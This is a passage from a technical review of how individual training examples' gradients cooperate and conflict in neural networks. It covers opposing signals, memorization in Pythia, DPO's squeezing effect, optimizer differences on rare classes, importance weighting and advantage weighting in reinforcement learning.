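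A better test of cause changes how the gradients combine. Chatterjee and Zielinski computed the mean gradients of three smaller batches and, for each parameter, used the median of the three instead of the mean gradient of a single batch. A contribution from a single image affects only one of the three means, so the median mostly discards it. They tried this on a version of ImageNet in which noise replaced half of the images. Ordinary training fitted both the photographs and the noise, while training with the median fitted only the photographs. Since nothing else differed between the two runs, the lack of support from other images kept the network from learning the noise.

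### Small groups that pull against each other

An average over all pairs gives little information about a few examples with very large gradients. To find such examples, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and selected the images whose losses rose or fell most after a training step. Many of these images belonged to pairs of groups that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels. One pair consisted of planes and other things, both against a blue sky. A step that strengthens the link from blue backgrounds to "plane" helps the first group and hurts the second by a similar amount. Cars and trucks formed another pair, because both have wheels and headlights. In text, one pair consisted of passages where "the" follows a colon and passages where a line break does.

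Early in training, the network has no better way to tell birds from planes, so it uses the sky and settles where the two groups' gradients balance. As training continues, the network's output becomes more sensitive to the features it uses. Eventually a step of ordinary size overshoots the balance point, and the next step overshoots it by more in the other direction.

A one-parameter model shows how this can stay hidden. Let $w$ be the strength of the link from blue to "plane", and let the loss be $(w-1)^2$ for the planes and $(w+1)^2$ for the other group, so their gradients cancel at $w = 0$. Suppose each step overshoots, multiplying $w$ by −1.2.

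| Step | $w$ | Loss on planes | Loss on the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 2.62 |
| 11 | −0.74 | 3.04 | 0.07 |

If the two groups make up 2% of the data, the overall average loss barely moves during these swings. In real networks, Rosenfeld and Risteski found that the swings grew until the overall loss spiked. In their account, the network then either relies less on the sky or jumps to a different region of parameter space. They also gave the network a solid sky-colored image during training. The network's predictions for this image first settled, then swung between "plane" and the other classes, while its internal response to the color slowly weakened.

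Milder versions of this affected the whole dataset. At any step, the loss rose on about half of the training pictures, even though the average loss fell over time. Some of the forgetting events that Toneva and colleagues counted may be swings of this kind.

Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted the pictures into groups by eye and gave no formal definition of an outlier, so it is unclear how much of the data such groups cover. Most of their experiments computed each step from the entire dataset. With small random batches, the paired groups still swung, but less regularly. In a small network trained with Adam, the parameters moved smoothly along one side of the balance instead of jumping across it, partly because Adam takes smaller steps in directions where the loss curves steeply.

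### Opposition between tokens

In language models, cancellation of this kind spreads across most of the data. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and compared the loss on each token at a given step with its loss after twice as many steps. They measured how far the changes cancel as

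$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta \ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta \ell_i\right|}.$$

$D$ is 0 if the loss moves in the same direction on every token and 1 if the rises exactly offset the falls. Within the first several thousand steps, $D$ rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. At 0.95, the loss rises by 47.5 units on some tokens for every 52.5 units it falls on others. Meanwhile, the average size of the change in a token's loss shrank from 0.75 to 0.5. The improvement in average loss equals this size times $1 - D$, so the improvement dropped from 0.375 to 0.025. Cancellation accounts for a factor of 10 in this slowdown, and smaller changes for a factor of 1.5.

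Mircea and colleagues named the pattern zero-sum learning and traced it to opposing gradients. In larger models, the slowdown came at a lower loss and the cancellation afterwards was weaker. They suggest that a larger model can move in more directions that help many tokens at once.

Gradients can cancel heavily even when training is going well. Wherever the average loss is lowest, the gradients must add up to zero, as they did for the nine examples with the answer 0 and the tenth with the answer 1. Much of language is also unpredictable. If identical contexts ending in a colon are sometimes followed by "the" and sometimes by a line break, those examples will oppose each other in a model of any size. The measure $D$ therefore mixes inequality at the optimum with inequality that occurs on the way to it. Cancellation is weaker in larger models, which suggests that limited capacity causes some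 of it.

A small training step lowers the average loss in proportion to the average dot product between examples' gradients, so the loss should begin to fall at about the time the gradients align. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) reports this pattern in models learning to predict time series. In models with random starting parameters, the gradients of 32 test examples were almost unrelated until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, when the loss began to fall. In models already trained on text, the gradients were aligned from the first step and the loss fell at once. Since the matching timing is expected, the informative finding is that training on text had aligned the gradients before training on time series began.

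### An exact split of each change in loss

The one-step formula is approximate and assumes plain gradient descent. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used a version that is exact and holds for AdamW. The change in the loss on a sequence $x$ over one step is

$$\Delta \ell(x) = -\sum_{\rho} \|\Phi(x)\|\,\|u_\rho\|\,\cos\bigl(\Phi(x), u_\rho\bigr).$$

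The sum runs over the parts of the step, with one part for each sequence in the batch, one for momentum (a running average of earlier gradients), and one for weight decay. Part $\rho$ subtracts the vector $u_\rho$ from the parameters. $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones.

Averaging the gradient along the step makes the equation exact. Suppose the loss is $w^2$ and a step takes $w$ from 1 to 0.5. The gradient at the start is 2, which gives an estimated drop of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The average gradient along the step is 1.5, which gives the true drop of $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$.

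Each part's effect is a product of three factors:

- the sensitivity $\|\Phi(x)\|$, or how strongly the loss on $x$ responds to changes in the parameters
- the size $\|u_\rho\|$ of the update
- their alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is positive when the update lowers the loss on $x$

Eichin and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They counted a sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 tokens exactly when given the sequence's first 32. The table shows their four groups of 32 sequences and the typical alignments in the 1-billion-parameter model over most of training.

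| Group | Copies in the training data | Alignment with its own update | Alignment with updates from other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized, repeated | more than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | increasingly negative |
| Memorized, rare | 5 or fewer | about 0.25 | near 0 |
| Not memorized, repeated | more than 5 | about 0.18 | near 0 |
| Not memorized, rare | 5 or fewer | about 0.18 | near 0 |

Sensitivity and update size followed similar trends in all four groups, so the groups differ most clearly in alignment. A sequence's own update has an alignment of only 0.18 with its gradient, whereas under plain gradient descent with a tiny step the value would be 1 for every sequence. The alignment is lower because Adam's rescaling turns the update away from the gradient. For example, if a sequence has the gradient $(1, 1)$ and recent gradients were ten times as large for the second parameter, the update is proportional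 to $(1, 0.1)$ and the alignment drops to 0.77. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from how Adam rescales their gradients, which a plain dot product of gradients would not capture.

The last column may explain why some texts need many copies. Until about step 128, updates from other data helped the repeated memorized sequences. From step 256, those updates raised the loss on these sequences, by a growing amount until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against them. Training keeps overwriting these sequences, so the model has to be trained on them again to restore them. Updates from other data are nearly perpendicular to the gradients of the rare memorized sequences, so the model can retain those after a few exposures. The overwriting was weaker in larger models, which fits the finding that larger models memorize more.

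Repeated sequences that the model had not memorized were not overwritten, so repetition alone does not cause the overwriting. Some of the opposition between examples' gradients may instead result from memorization. Once the loss on a text is far below what training on the rest of the data would give, most changes to the parameters will probably raise that loss.

Eichin and colleagues also argue that much memorization happens very early. The model's loss on repeated memorized sequences separated from its loss on the unmemorized groups by step 256, and its loss on rare memorized sequences did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. But the Pythia developers found that memorized sequences were spread evenly over the run, so the model had probably not yet seen most of the rare ones by step 1,000. Their loss more likely separated early because they were easier to predict to begin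 with.

### Predicting and removing memorized text

If these measures capture what leads to memorization, they should predict it. Eichin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell the 64 memorized sequences from the 64 others, using measurements from a single point in training, and tested it on held-out sequences.

| Model and step | Loss only | Split only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, step 10,000 | 84.4% | 75.0% | 90.6% |
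| 6.9 billion parameters, step 10,000 | 77.3% | – | 88.3% |

When the classifier used both the loss and the split, its accuracy for the smaller model peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000. The loss alone was a better predictor than the split alone. At step 10,000, adding the split to the loss gave 8 more correct predictions out of 128 sequences for the smaller model and 14 more for the larger one. Alignment with the sequence's own update was the strongest positive predictor when the classifier used only the split. Once the classifier also had the loss, that alignment added little, but sensitivity and alignment with other data still helped. Half of the test sequences were memorized, a far larger share than in a real corpus.

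Eichin and colleagues then tried to remove the memorized text. For each parameter, they added up how much the memorized sequences' own updates had lowered the loss through it, then zeroed the parameters with the largest totals. They left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, because zeroing parameters there damaged the model's predictions in general. With measurements up to step 2,000, after they zeroed about 1 in 5,000 of the remaining parameters in the finished 1-billion-parameter model, it could recite almost none of the 64 sequences. With later measurements, zeroing 1 in 50,000 was enough. The smaller interventions raised the loss on unmemorized sequences by less than 0.1.

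This shows that the chosen parameters matter for recitation, but not that they store the texts. Exact recitation is easy to break. If a model's accuracy on each token falls from 100% to 90%, it completes all 32 tokens in only about 3% of cases. In the same model, zeroing a single attention head in the first layer left just 6 of the 64 sequences intact and raised the loss on the others by about 0.25. One head is unlikely to hold dozens of unrelated passages, so it more likely does something that all recitation depends on, such as copying from context. The researchers found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. They also had trouble with the criterion, because 10% to 20% of the sequences on the published list of memorized text failed the test on their hardware.

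The equation is exact for a given step, but Eichin and colleagues applied it to simulated steps because the Pythia developers released saved copies of the parameters without the optimizer's state. At each saved copy, the researchers simulated one step using a batch from the end of the training data, with the sequences under study added. They left out momentum, which has 90% of the weight in a real step under these models' settings. They estimated Adam's rescaling from 256 other sequences and calculated that this puts the updates off by about 4%, or up to 10% if the gradients contain many extreme values. The missing momentum is the larger concern, although it consists of gradients from earlier batches, which probably resemble the gradient in the simulated step.

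An alignment near zero can also mean that an update helps a sequence in one layer and hurts it in another, so the effects cancel in the sum over layers. In the breakdown by layer, most of the overwriting of repeated text occurred in the lowest four layers, and the rare memorized sequences showed much less of it there. This supports the claim that training on other data does not affect the rare sequences, but opposite effects on individual sequences could still cancel in an average over 32 of them.

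### Answers that the model never trained on

In fine-tuning, researchers can observe interference on text that is not in the training data. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) trained Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 questions with a preferred answer to each. For 500 of the questions, they tracked the probability of other answers every 25 updates.

| Answer tracked | Change in probability during training |
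|---|---|
| The preferred answer | rises throughout |
| A paraphrase of it, or a worse answer to the same question | rises slightly, then falls |
| The preferred answer to a different training question | rises throughout, more slowly |
| The words of the preferred answer in random order | falls throughout |

Training on an answer raises the probability of similar text because their gradients align, but it also pushes the probabilities of other answers down because all the probabilities must add up to 1. As the model fits the training answers, their gradients shrink and the upward effect fades, which is why the probability of the paraphrases rises and then falls. Scrambled words have too little in common with the answers to benefit from the upward effect.

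The result in the third row may explain some hallucinations. The model becomes more likely to answer one question with material that belongs to another, even though it never trained on that question and answer together. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a hypothesis, and they measured probabilities rather than how often the models gave such answers.

Examples can have similar gradients without having similar meanings. The answers that ChatGPT had written all had very similar gradients, whatever they were about, perhaps because they shared a style. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) tries to separate the effects of form and content by putting the same questions into different answer formats, which gives 35 datasets that can differ in format alone or in task alone. It also leaves out the parameters that represent individual tokens, so that shared vocabulary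 can't make two datasets look aligned.

Interference is stronger when training lowers an answer's probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the probability of both answers fell over time, as did the probability of every other kind of answer in the table. The lost probability went to the outputs that were already most likely. The log probability of the most likely tokens, selected one position at a time, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs.

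They call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from how a model turns scores into probabilities. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and a gradient step of size 1 on their scores pushes the third one down. The new probabilities are about 90%, 9% and 1%. The step raises the other two scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so the first answer's score rises much more and the second answer loses two fifths of its probability, although the step did not target it. In DPO, the preferred answer is often in the second answer's position, because people or other models wrote it and the model being trained gives it a low probability. DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, but the squeeze can outweigh that push. Ren explains that the squeeze grows as the rejected answer becomes less likely, so it worsens as training continues. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization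 in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where pushing an answer down makes errors grow fastest.

If the squeeze is strongest on unlikely answers, making the rejected answers more likely beforehand should weaken it. Ren and Sutherland tested this by fine-tuning a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers before applying DPO. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons against a model fine-tuned in the usual way. After four epochs of DPO on both, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Other answers also lost probability more slowly, as expected from a weaker squeeze.

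## Experiments that change the weights or the optimizer

Experiments have found that the training loss alone does not determine what a network learns from each example. A language model learns rare words at very different speeds under SGD and Adam, even when both minimize the same loss on the same text. An image classifier can end up nearly the same whether the loss weights pictures of cats 256 times as much as pictures of dogs or 1/256 as much.

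### Rare words under SGD and Adam

A few common words make up much of any text, and many rare words make up the rest. Roughly, the $k$th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$ (Zipf's law). In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) asked whether this imbalance explains why Adam trains language models so much faster than SGD. They trained GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia articles. To follow its progress, they sorted the tokens it had to predict from common to rare and divided them into groups of about 10% of the data each. The first group contained only a few different tokens and the last contained many, but each group had about the same total weight in the loss.

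Adam lowered the loss on every group of tokens. SGD lowered it on the common tokens but made little or no progress on the rare ones. After 15,000 steps with SGD, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. The pattern was the same on text the model had not trained on, so Adam's progress on rare tokens was not just memorization.

Text differs from photographs in many ways, so the researchers also created the imbalance in a set of images. They took the ten classes of handwritten digits in MNIST, with about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes with 5 images each, so that the large and small classes each made up half of the data. They made the new classes by copying digits and drawing a small barcode in one corner, so the label depended on both the digit and the barcode. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the small classes, while Adam made progress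 on both halves. When the researchers trained the same network on the barcoded images alone, both optimizers reached negligible error within 200 steps. Gradient descent could therefore learn the barcoded classes, and failed on them only when the dataset also contained much larger classes.

In the MNIST test, gradient descent learned rare classes more slowly than common ones even though every step used the entire dataset, so the gap can't be due to small random batches that seldom include rare classes. A gap also appeared in a linear classifier whose inputs were random numbers unrelated to the labels, and it depended on how similar the inputs were. When the inputs were nearly perpendicular to one another, gradient descent learned rare classes as fast as common ones, because the examples of a common class did not reinforce each other and its size gave it no advantage.

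In a smaller version of the linear test, gradient descent eventually fitted every class, but the loss on the rarest classes did not fall below its starting value until after 1,000 steps. The optimizers therefore differ mainly in how evenly they learn the classes on the way to fitting them all, although on a large problem the whole training run can end while learning is still uneven.

### Why no single step size suits every class

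Kunstner and colleagues explain the gap with a deliberately simple model. Each class $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the data and has its own parameter $w_k$, which starts at 1 and should end at 0. The loss on the class is $\frac{1}{2}w_k^2$, so the average loss is $\sum_k p_k \cdot \frac{1}{2}w_k^2$ and its derivative with respect to $w_k$ is $p_k w_k$. A gradient step of size $a$ therefore gives

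$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - a\,p_k w_k = (1 - a\,p_k)\,w_k,$$

and after $t$ steps the remaining distance is $(1 - a\,p_k)^t$.

Suppose one class has half of the data and 500 other classes have 0.1% each, so the rare classes together have the same total weight as the common one. With $a = 1$, after 100 steps the common class has $0.5^{100}$, or about $10^{-30}$, of its distance left, while each rare class still has $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. The average loss has fallen by 59%, mostly because of the common class.

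Larger steps do not solve the problem. At $a = 4$, the parameter of the common class alternates between 1 and −1 and gets no closer to 0, and after 100 steps the rare classes still have 67% of their distance left. The class frequencies play the same role as the eigenvalues in least-squares regression.

The sign descent optimizer moves every parameter by the same fixed amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. The share $p_k$ affects the size of the gradient but not its sign, so it doesn't affect the step. With steps of 0.01, all 501 parameters reach 0 at step 100. Adam behaves similarly because it divides each parameter's gradient by that gradient's recent size. However, fixed-size steps can keep a parameter oscillating around its best value.

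When Kunstner and colleagues trained the last layer of a small transformer, sign descent did about as well as Adam on rare words. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length in gradient descent helped much less. So how the optimizer divides each step among the parameters matters more than how long the step is. They also proved a version of the result for cross-entropy, assuming that all examples of a class are identical and the classes don't overlap. Under gradient descent, the loss on class $k$ eventually falls in proportion to $1/(p_k t)$, so a class that is a thousandth as common takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the time does not depend on how common the class is.

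The number of training steps needed also depends on the size of the vocabulary. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, analyzed a linear model that predicts each word from the previous one. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law, gradient descent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to $d^{0.9}$ to close 90% of the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss, where $d$ is the vocabulary size. Sign descent with a well-chosen step size needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. Quadrupling the vocabulary therefore multiplies the number of steps by about 3.5 for gradient descent and by 2 for sign descent. Measurements on web text agreed with these predictions. Sign descent's advantage depends on how word frequencies are distributed. If they fall with the square of the rank, gradient descent needs no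 more steps for a larger vocabulary, but sign descent still does.

If class imbalance slows SGD, giving rare classes more weight should help, and it does. Kunstner and colleagues multiplied each example's loss by $1/\sqrt{p_k}$, where $p_k$ is the frequency of the example's class. On all four problems they tried, SGD lowered the unweighted loss faster when it minimized this weighted loss than when it minimized the unweighted loss directly. Weights of $1/p_k$, which give every class the same total weight, did better on two of the problems and worse on the other two. Reweighting did not improve Adam, probably because Adam already compensates for much of the imbalance.

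### Muon and the rarest facts

Adam rescales each parameter's step separately, whereas Muon evens out the update to each weight matrix as a whole. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how this difference affects the learning of rare facts. They trained a 160-million-parameter model to answer questions about invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The table gives the share of answers whose first token was correct after 10,000 steps. The people in each row account for 98,304 training questions in total, so every row has the same total weight in the loss.

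| Training questions per person | People | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1,024 | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 | 4,096 | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| 6 | 16,384 | 13% | 26% | 98% |

Halfway through training, the accuracies in the last row were far from their final values, at 32% for Muon and 11% for Adam. In the middle row, Adam's accuracy rose from 30% at that point to 89% by the end. Adam therefore seems to learn the same facts later than Muon, and longer training might close much of the remaining gap.

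Muon also trains faster in general. On ordinary web text, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam, so a comparison after equal numbers of steps favors Muon on almost any measure. Wang and colleagues got more specific evidence by mixing the optimizers. They used Muon only for the parts of the model that researchers believe store facts (the feed-forward layers and two of the four kinds of attention matrix) and Adam for the other two kinds of attention matrix. Accuracy on the rarest people was 95%. When they used Muon only for those other two kinds, which determine which tokens the model attends to, accuracy was 29%, about the same as with Adam alone.

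*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) derives exactly how fast gradient descent and a simplified version of Muon learn each class in a linear classifier with squared error. In one setting, the most common class makes up 50% of the data and the rarest 20%. By the paper's formulas, when gradient descent has learned half of what it will ever learn about the common class, it has learned 30% of what it will learn about the rare one. When simplified Muon has learned half of the common class, it has learned 65% of the rare one, because it learns both at the same speed and has less to learn about the rare one. Both optimizers end at the same solution, so the rare class benefits only if training stops early.

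In their experiments with neural networks, Muon had a clear advantage over SGD but not over Adam. One test used Shah and colleagues' joined digits and photographs, but the digit matched the label only 95% of the time, while the photograph always did. Muon did better than SGD on the worst group throughout training, but Adam eventually caught up with Muon. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Adam was more accurate than Muon on the worst group. Weighting the loss balanced learning more strongly than Muon did, but it requires knowing each example's group.

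*Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) suggests another reason for the difference. It measures how sharply the loss curves along each update, since sharper curvature limits the size of a useful step. In a model with 9 million parameters, switching from balanced to strongly imbalanced data raised this measure by 46% for Adam and by 25% for Muon.

### Importance weights that fade

Importance weighting multiplies the losses of chosen examples by larger or smaller factors. Researchers use it when their training data differ from the cases the model will face, for instance when an illness is rarer in the data than among future patients. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. They recorded the share of new pictures each network labeled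 as dogs.

Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights. After 1,000 epochs, no clear relationship remained, either on cats and dogs or on pictures of other things, such as ships. On an average test picture, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave the same label. Among networks trained with the same weights but different random starting parameters, 78% agreed. The figures are not quite comparable because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes much of the random variation.

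The effect also faded when the researchers gave 5% of the training pictures the wrong label, and when they used Adam instead of SGD. It faded too when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognize paraphrases. With the more extreme weights this took more than 100 epochs, while practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, discarding some of the pictures of one class did have a lasting effect. The network labeled more new pictures as the other class, and giving the remaining pictures a larger weight did not restore the balance. In the average loss, 1,000 cat pictures with a weight of 5 count as much as 5,000 with a weight of 1. But the larger set has 4,000 more pictures that the network has to classify correctly, and these can change where it draws the boundary between the classes.

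### Why the effect fades

Byrd and Lipton based their experiments on a theorem by Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy and gradient descent. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, the parameters keep growing, but the boundary approaches the one with the largest margin, meaning the one farthest from the nearest examples. The position of that largest-margin boundary depends on where the examples are, not on their weights in the loss.

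A one-dimensional example shows what happens to the weights. Put a cat at $x = -1$ and a dog at $x = 1$, and let the model's score for "dog" be $s(x - b)$, where $b$ is the position of the boundary and $s$ is the steepness of the score. For confident predictions, cross-entropy is close to an exponential. If the dog has weight $v$ and the cat has weight 1, the total loss is therefore approximately

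$$v\,e^{-s(1-b)} + e^{-s(1+b)}.$$

For a given steepness, this is lowest when

$$b = -\frac{\ln v}{2s}.$$

With equal weights, the boundary is at 0, halfway between the two animals. With a weight of 256 on the dog, it is at −0.55 when $s$ is 5, at −0.28 when $s$ is 10 and at −0.03 when $s$ is 100. The shift shrinks as the parameters grow. But in a linear model, $s$ grows only with the logarithm of training time, so the effect of the weights can take a very long time to disappear.

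For the same reason, equally weighted examples come to contribute very unequally to the gradient in ordinary training. Suppose two correctly classified examples have the same weight, one at distance 1 from the boundary and the other at distance 2. When $s$ is 10, the nearer example has about 22,000 times the loss of the farther one, and its gradient is larger by a similar factor. With enough training, the few examples closest to the boundary produce almost all of the gradient.

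Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, extended the theorem to weighted losses. If a linear model can separate the data, the loss weights don't change the boundary that training approaches, but they can change how quickly training approaches it. Larger weights on examples near the boundary can speed this up. If the classes overlap and the model can't separate them, part of its solution settles at finite values that depend on the loss weights. The regression model with one parameter and ten examples was an example of this second case, so reweighting moved its optimum.

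### Where weights keep their effect

Loss weights have a lasting effect when the network can't fit all of its training examples, because they influence which examples it gets wrong. This is also why Gu and colleagues' language models, which had limited capacity, could learn rare facts only when those facts made up a large enough share of the data.

Regularization can preserve the effect of example weights even when the network has capacity to spare. An L2 penalty, a kind of weight decay, keeps the steepness $s$ finite, so a weighted example can shift the boundary permanently. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty preserved some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training but does not penalize large parameters, did not. With an L2 penalty, the example weights are hard to choose because their effect depends on the strength of the penalty. In the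 one-dimensional example, the same weight shifts the boundary about twice as far if the penalty holds $s$ at 5 instead of 10. The effect also persisted for 1,000 epochs in a ResNet with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, but the researchers could not say exactly why.

Weights also matter if training stops early, as it usually does. After three or four epochs of fine-tuning, BERT is still well short of the point where the effect of strong weights fades.

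Sagawa and colleagues developed group-robust training for data in which some groups are rare. The method minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, in effect shifting weight towards that group during training. If a network can fit all of its training examples, however, every group's loss goes to zero. A network that has memorized a group's examples then has the same training loss as one that has learned to recognize the group. They found that the method needed early stopping or a stronger L2 penalty than usual to work well on new data.

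Some language model developers go further and give many tokens a weight of zero. For Rho-1, a 2024 language model, the developers first trained a reference model on carefully chosen text. They then scored each token in the main training data by subtracting its loss under the reference model from its loss under the model in training, and trained only on the highest-scoring tokens. Suppose the model in training has a loss of 4.0 on a digit in a random serial number and 2.0 on the next step of a calculation, while the reference model's losses are 3.9 and 0.5. The scores are 0.1 and 1.5, so the method selects the calculation step even though the digit has twice the loss. High loss alone would be a poor guide because no amount of training makes random digits predictable.

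On mathematical web text, selecting tokens this way gave better results on mathematics problems than training on every token. Some of the improvement may come from the chosen text used to train the reference model, since ordinary training on the same web pages does not use that text.

### Applying the weights after training

When weights do change what a network learns, they can make its predictions worse even by the standard that the weights express. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper by four economists, studied networks that diagnose chest X-rays. Missing a case of pneumonia is much more harmful than a false alarm, so one might give X-rays with pneumonia 99 times the weight of the others during training. The researchers compared this with ordinary unweighted training followed by an adjustment to the predictions. If an unweighted network gives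 pneumonia a probability of $q$ and the alternative a probability of $1-q$, the adjusted prediction is

$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1 - q)}.$$

This formula turns a probability of 1% into 50%, 10% into 92% and 50% into 99%. They then scored both approaches by the weighted loss on new images. Each number in the table is an average over five runs, and lower is better.

| Class with 99 times the weight | Weights used during training | Weights applied afterwards |
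|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 |
| Infiltration (abnormal material in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 |
| Cats (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 |
| Maple trees (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 |

Training without weights and adjusting afterwards worked better in every case, even though only training with weights minimized the weighted loss directly. The networks learned more that helped them detect pneumonia when X-rays with pneumonia had their ordinary weight. Without the adjustment, however, networks trained without weights had a higher weighted loss than those trained with them.

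Autor and colleagues attribute the result to the weights changing how much the network gains from telling images apart. With a weight of 99, the best prediction is 92% for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. These predictions are so close that learning to tell the X-rays apart lowers the weighted loss very little, and the gradient for learning the difference is weak. At very small probabilities, the weights make such distinctions more valuable, so the theory allows for tasks in which weighted training works better.

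Random noise may also contribute. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, but with a weight of 99 they had nearly a quarter of the total weight, so accidental features of a few images could have had a large effect on the network. The economists reject a related statistical explanation because, if it were correct, unweighted training would have an advantage even without the adjustment. That objection does not rule out noise, because without the adjustment, the predictions from unweighted training are wrong for the weighted measure however well the network has learned. Collecting more X-rays with pneumonia while keeping their share of the data fixed would help to separate the two explanations, since it would reduce the noise without changing the shape of the weighted loss.

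## Reinforcement learning: how the model's own sampling sets the effective weight

In ordinary training, the examples exist before training starts and have equal weight unless someone changes it. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own training examples, so its output probabilities determine how often each kind appears. Developers give a language model a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and sample several answers. A grader, often a simple program, gives each answer a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward. The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

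Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, much as ordinary training tries to lower the average loss. Each prompt has the same nominal weight in the average reward, but the grader can only reward answers the model writes. If two answers are equally good, the one the model writes more often can therefore have much more influence on training.

### Probability times advantage

Take one prompt and a short list of possible answers. The model has a score $z_a$ for answer $a$ and converts the scores into probabilities $\pi_a$ that add up to 1. If answer $a$ earns a reward of $r_a$, the average reward is $J = \sum_a \pi_a r_a$, and its derivative with respect to the score is

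$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a} = \pi_a\,(r_a - J).$$

The update to an answer's score is therefore proportional to its probability times its advantage. The table shows one step of size 1 for three answers, with an average reward of 0.4.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Update to score | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.18 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.06 | 0.11 |
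| C | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.24 | 0.50 |

Outputs A and B are equally good, but the model writes A three times as often, so A gets three times the update. After the step, A is 3.4 times as likely as B, up from 3 times.

Supervised fine-tuning instead gives unlikely answers a larger push. If a person supplies the only correct answer and the model gives it a probability of $p$, cross-entropy pushes its score up by $1-p$, the gap between prediction and label that Ren described. RL with a reward of 1 for the same answer pushes its score up by $p(1-p)$. The two gradients point in the same direction, since the gradient of $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. RL on such a prompt is therefore like supervised training with the loss multiplied by the model's own success rate, which changes as the model learns.

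### Prompts that teach nothing

The training program can't compute the average reward over all possible answers, so it uses the average over the few it has sampled. If the sampled answers all earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the step. With eight answers and pass-or-fail rewards, the chance of getting at least one pass and one fail is $1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$, where $p$ is the probability that an answer passes.

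| Success rate | Push in supervised training | Average push in RL | Chance of a signal from eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% |

A prompt that the model solves once in a hundred attempts gives no learning signal more than nine times out of ten. Developers would have to sample 69 answers to have an even chance of getting one. Prompts that the model nearly always solves give a signal just as rarely, but the model has little left to learn from them. During a run, a hard prompt therefore has almost no influence until the model begins to solve it, either by luck or because of what it has learned from other prompts. The prompt's influence peaks when the model solves it about half the time, then fades.

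A pass-or-fail reward also carries little information, at most one bit per answer and only about 0.08 bits on average when the success rate is 1%. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that answers ran to more than 10,000 tokens when developers trained models like OpenAI's o1 on long chains of reasoning. On that estimate, the model received less than one bit per 10,000 tokens it generated. Supervised training, by contrast, gives the model a correct next token at every position.

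### What normalization changes

Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which rescales the advantages within each group of answers to the same prompt. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the rule as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

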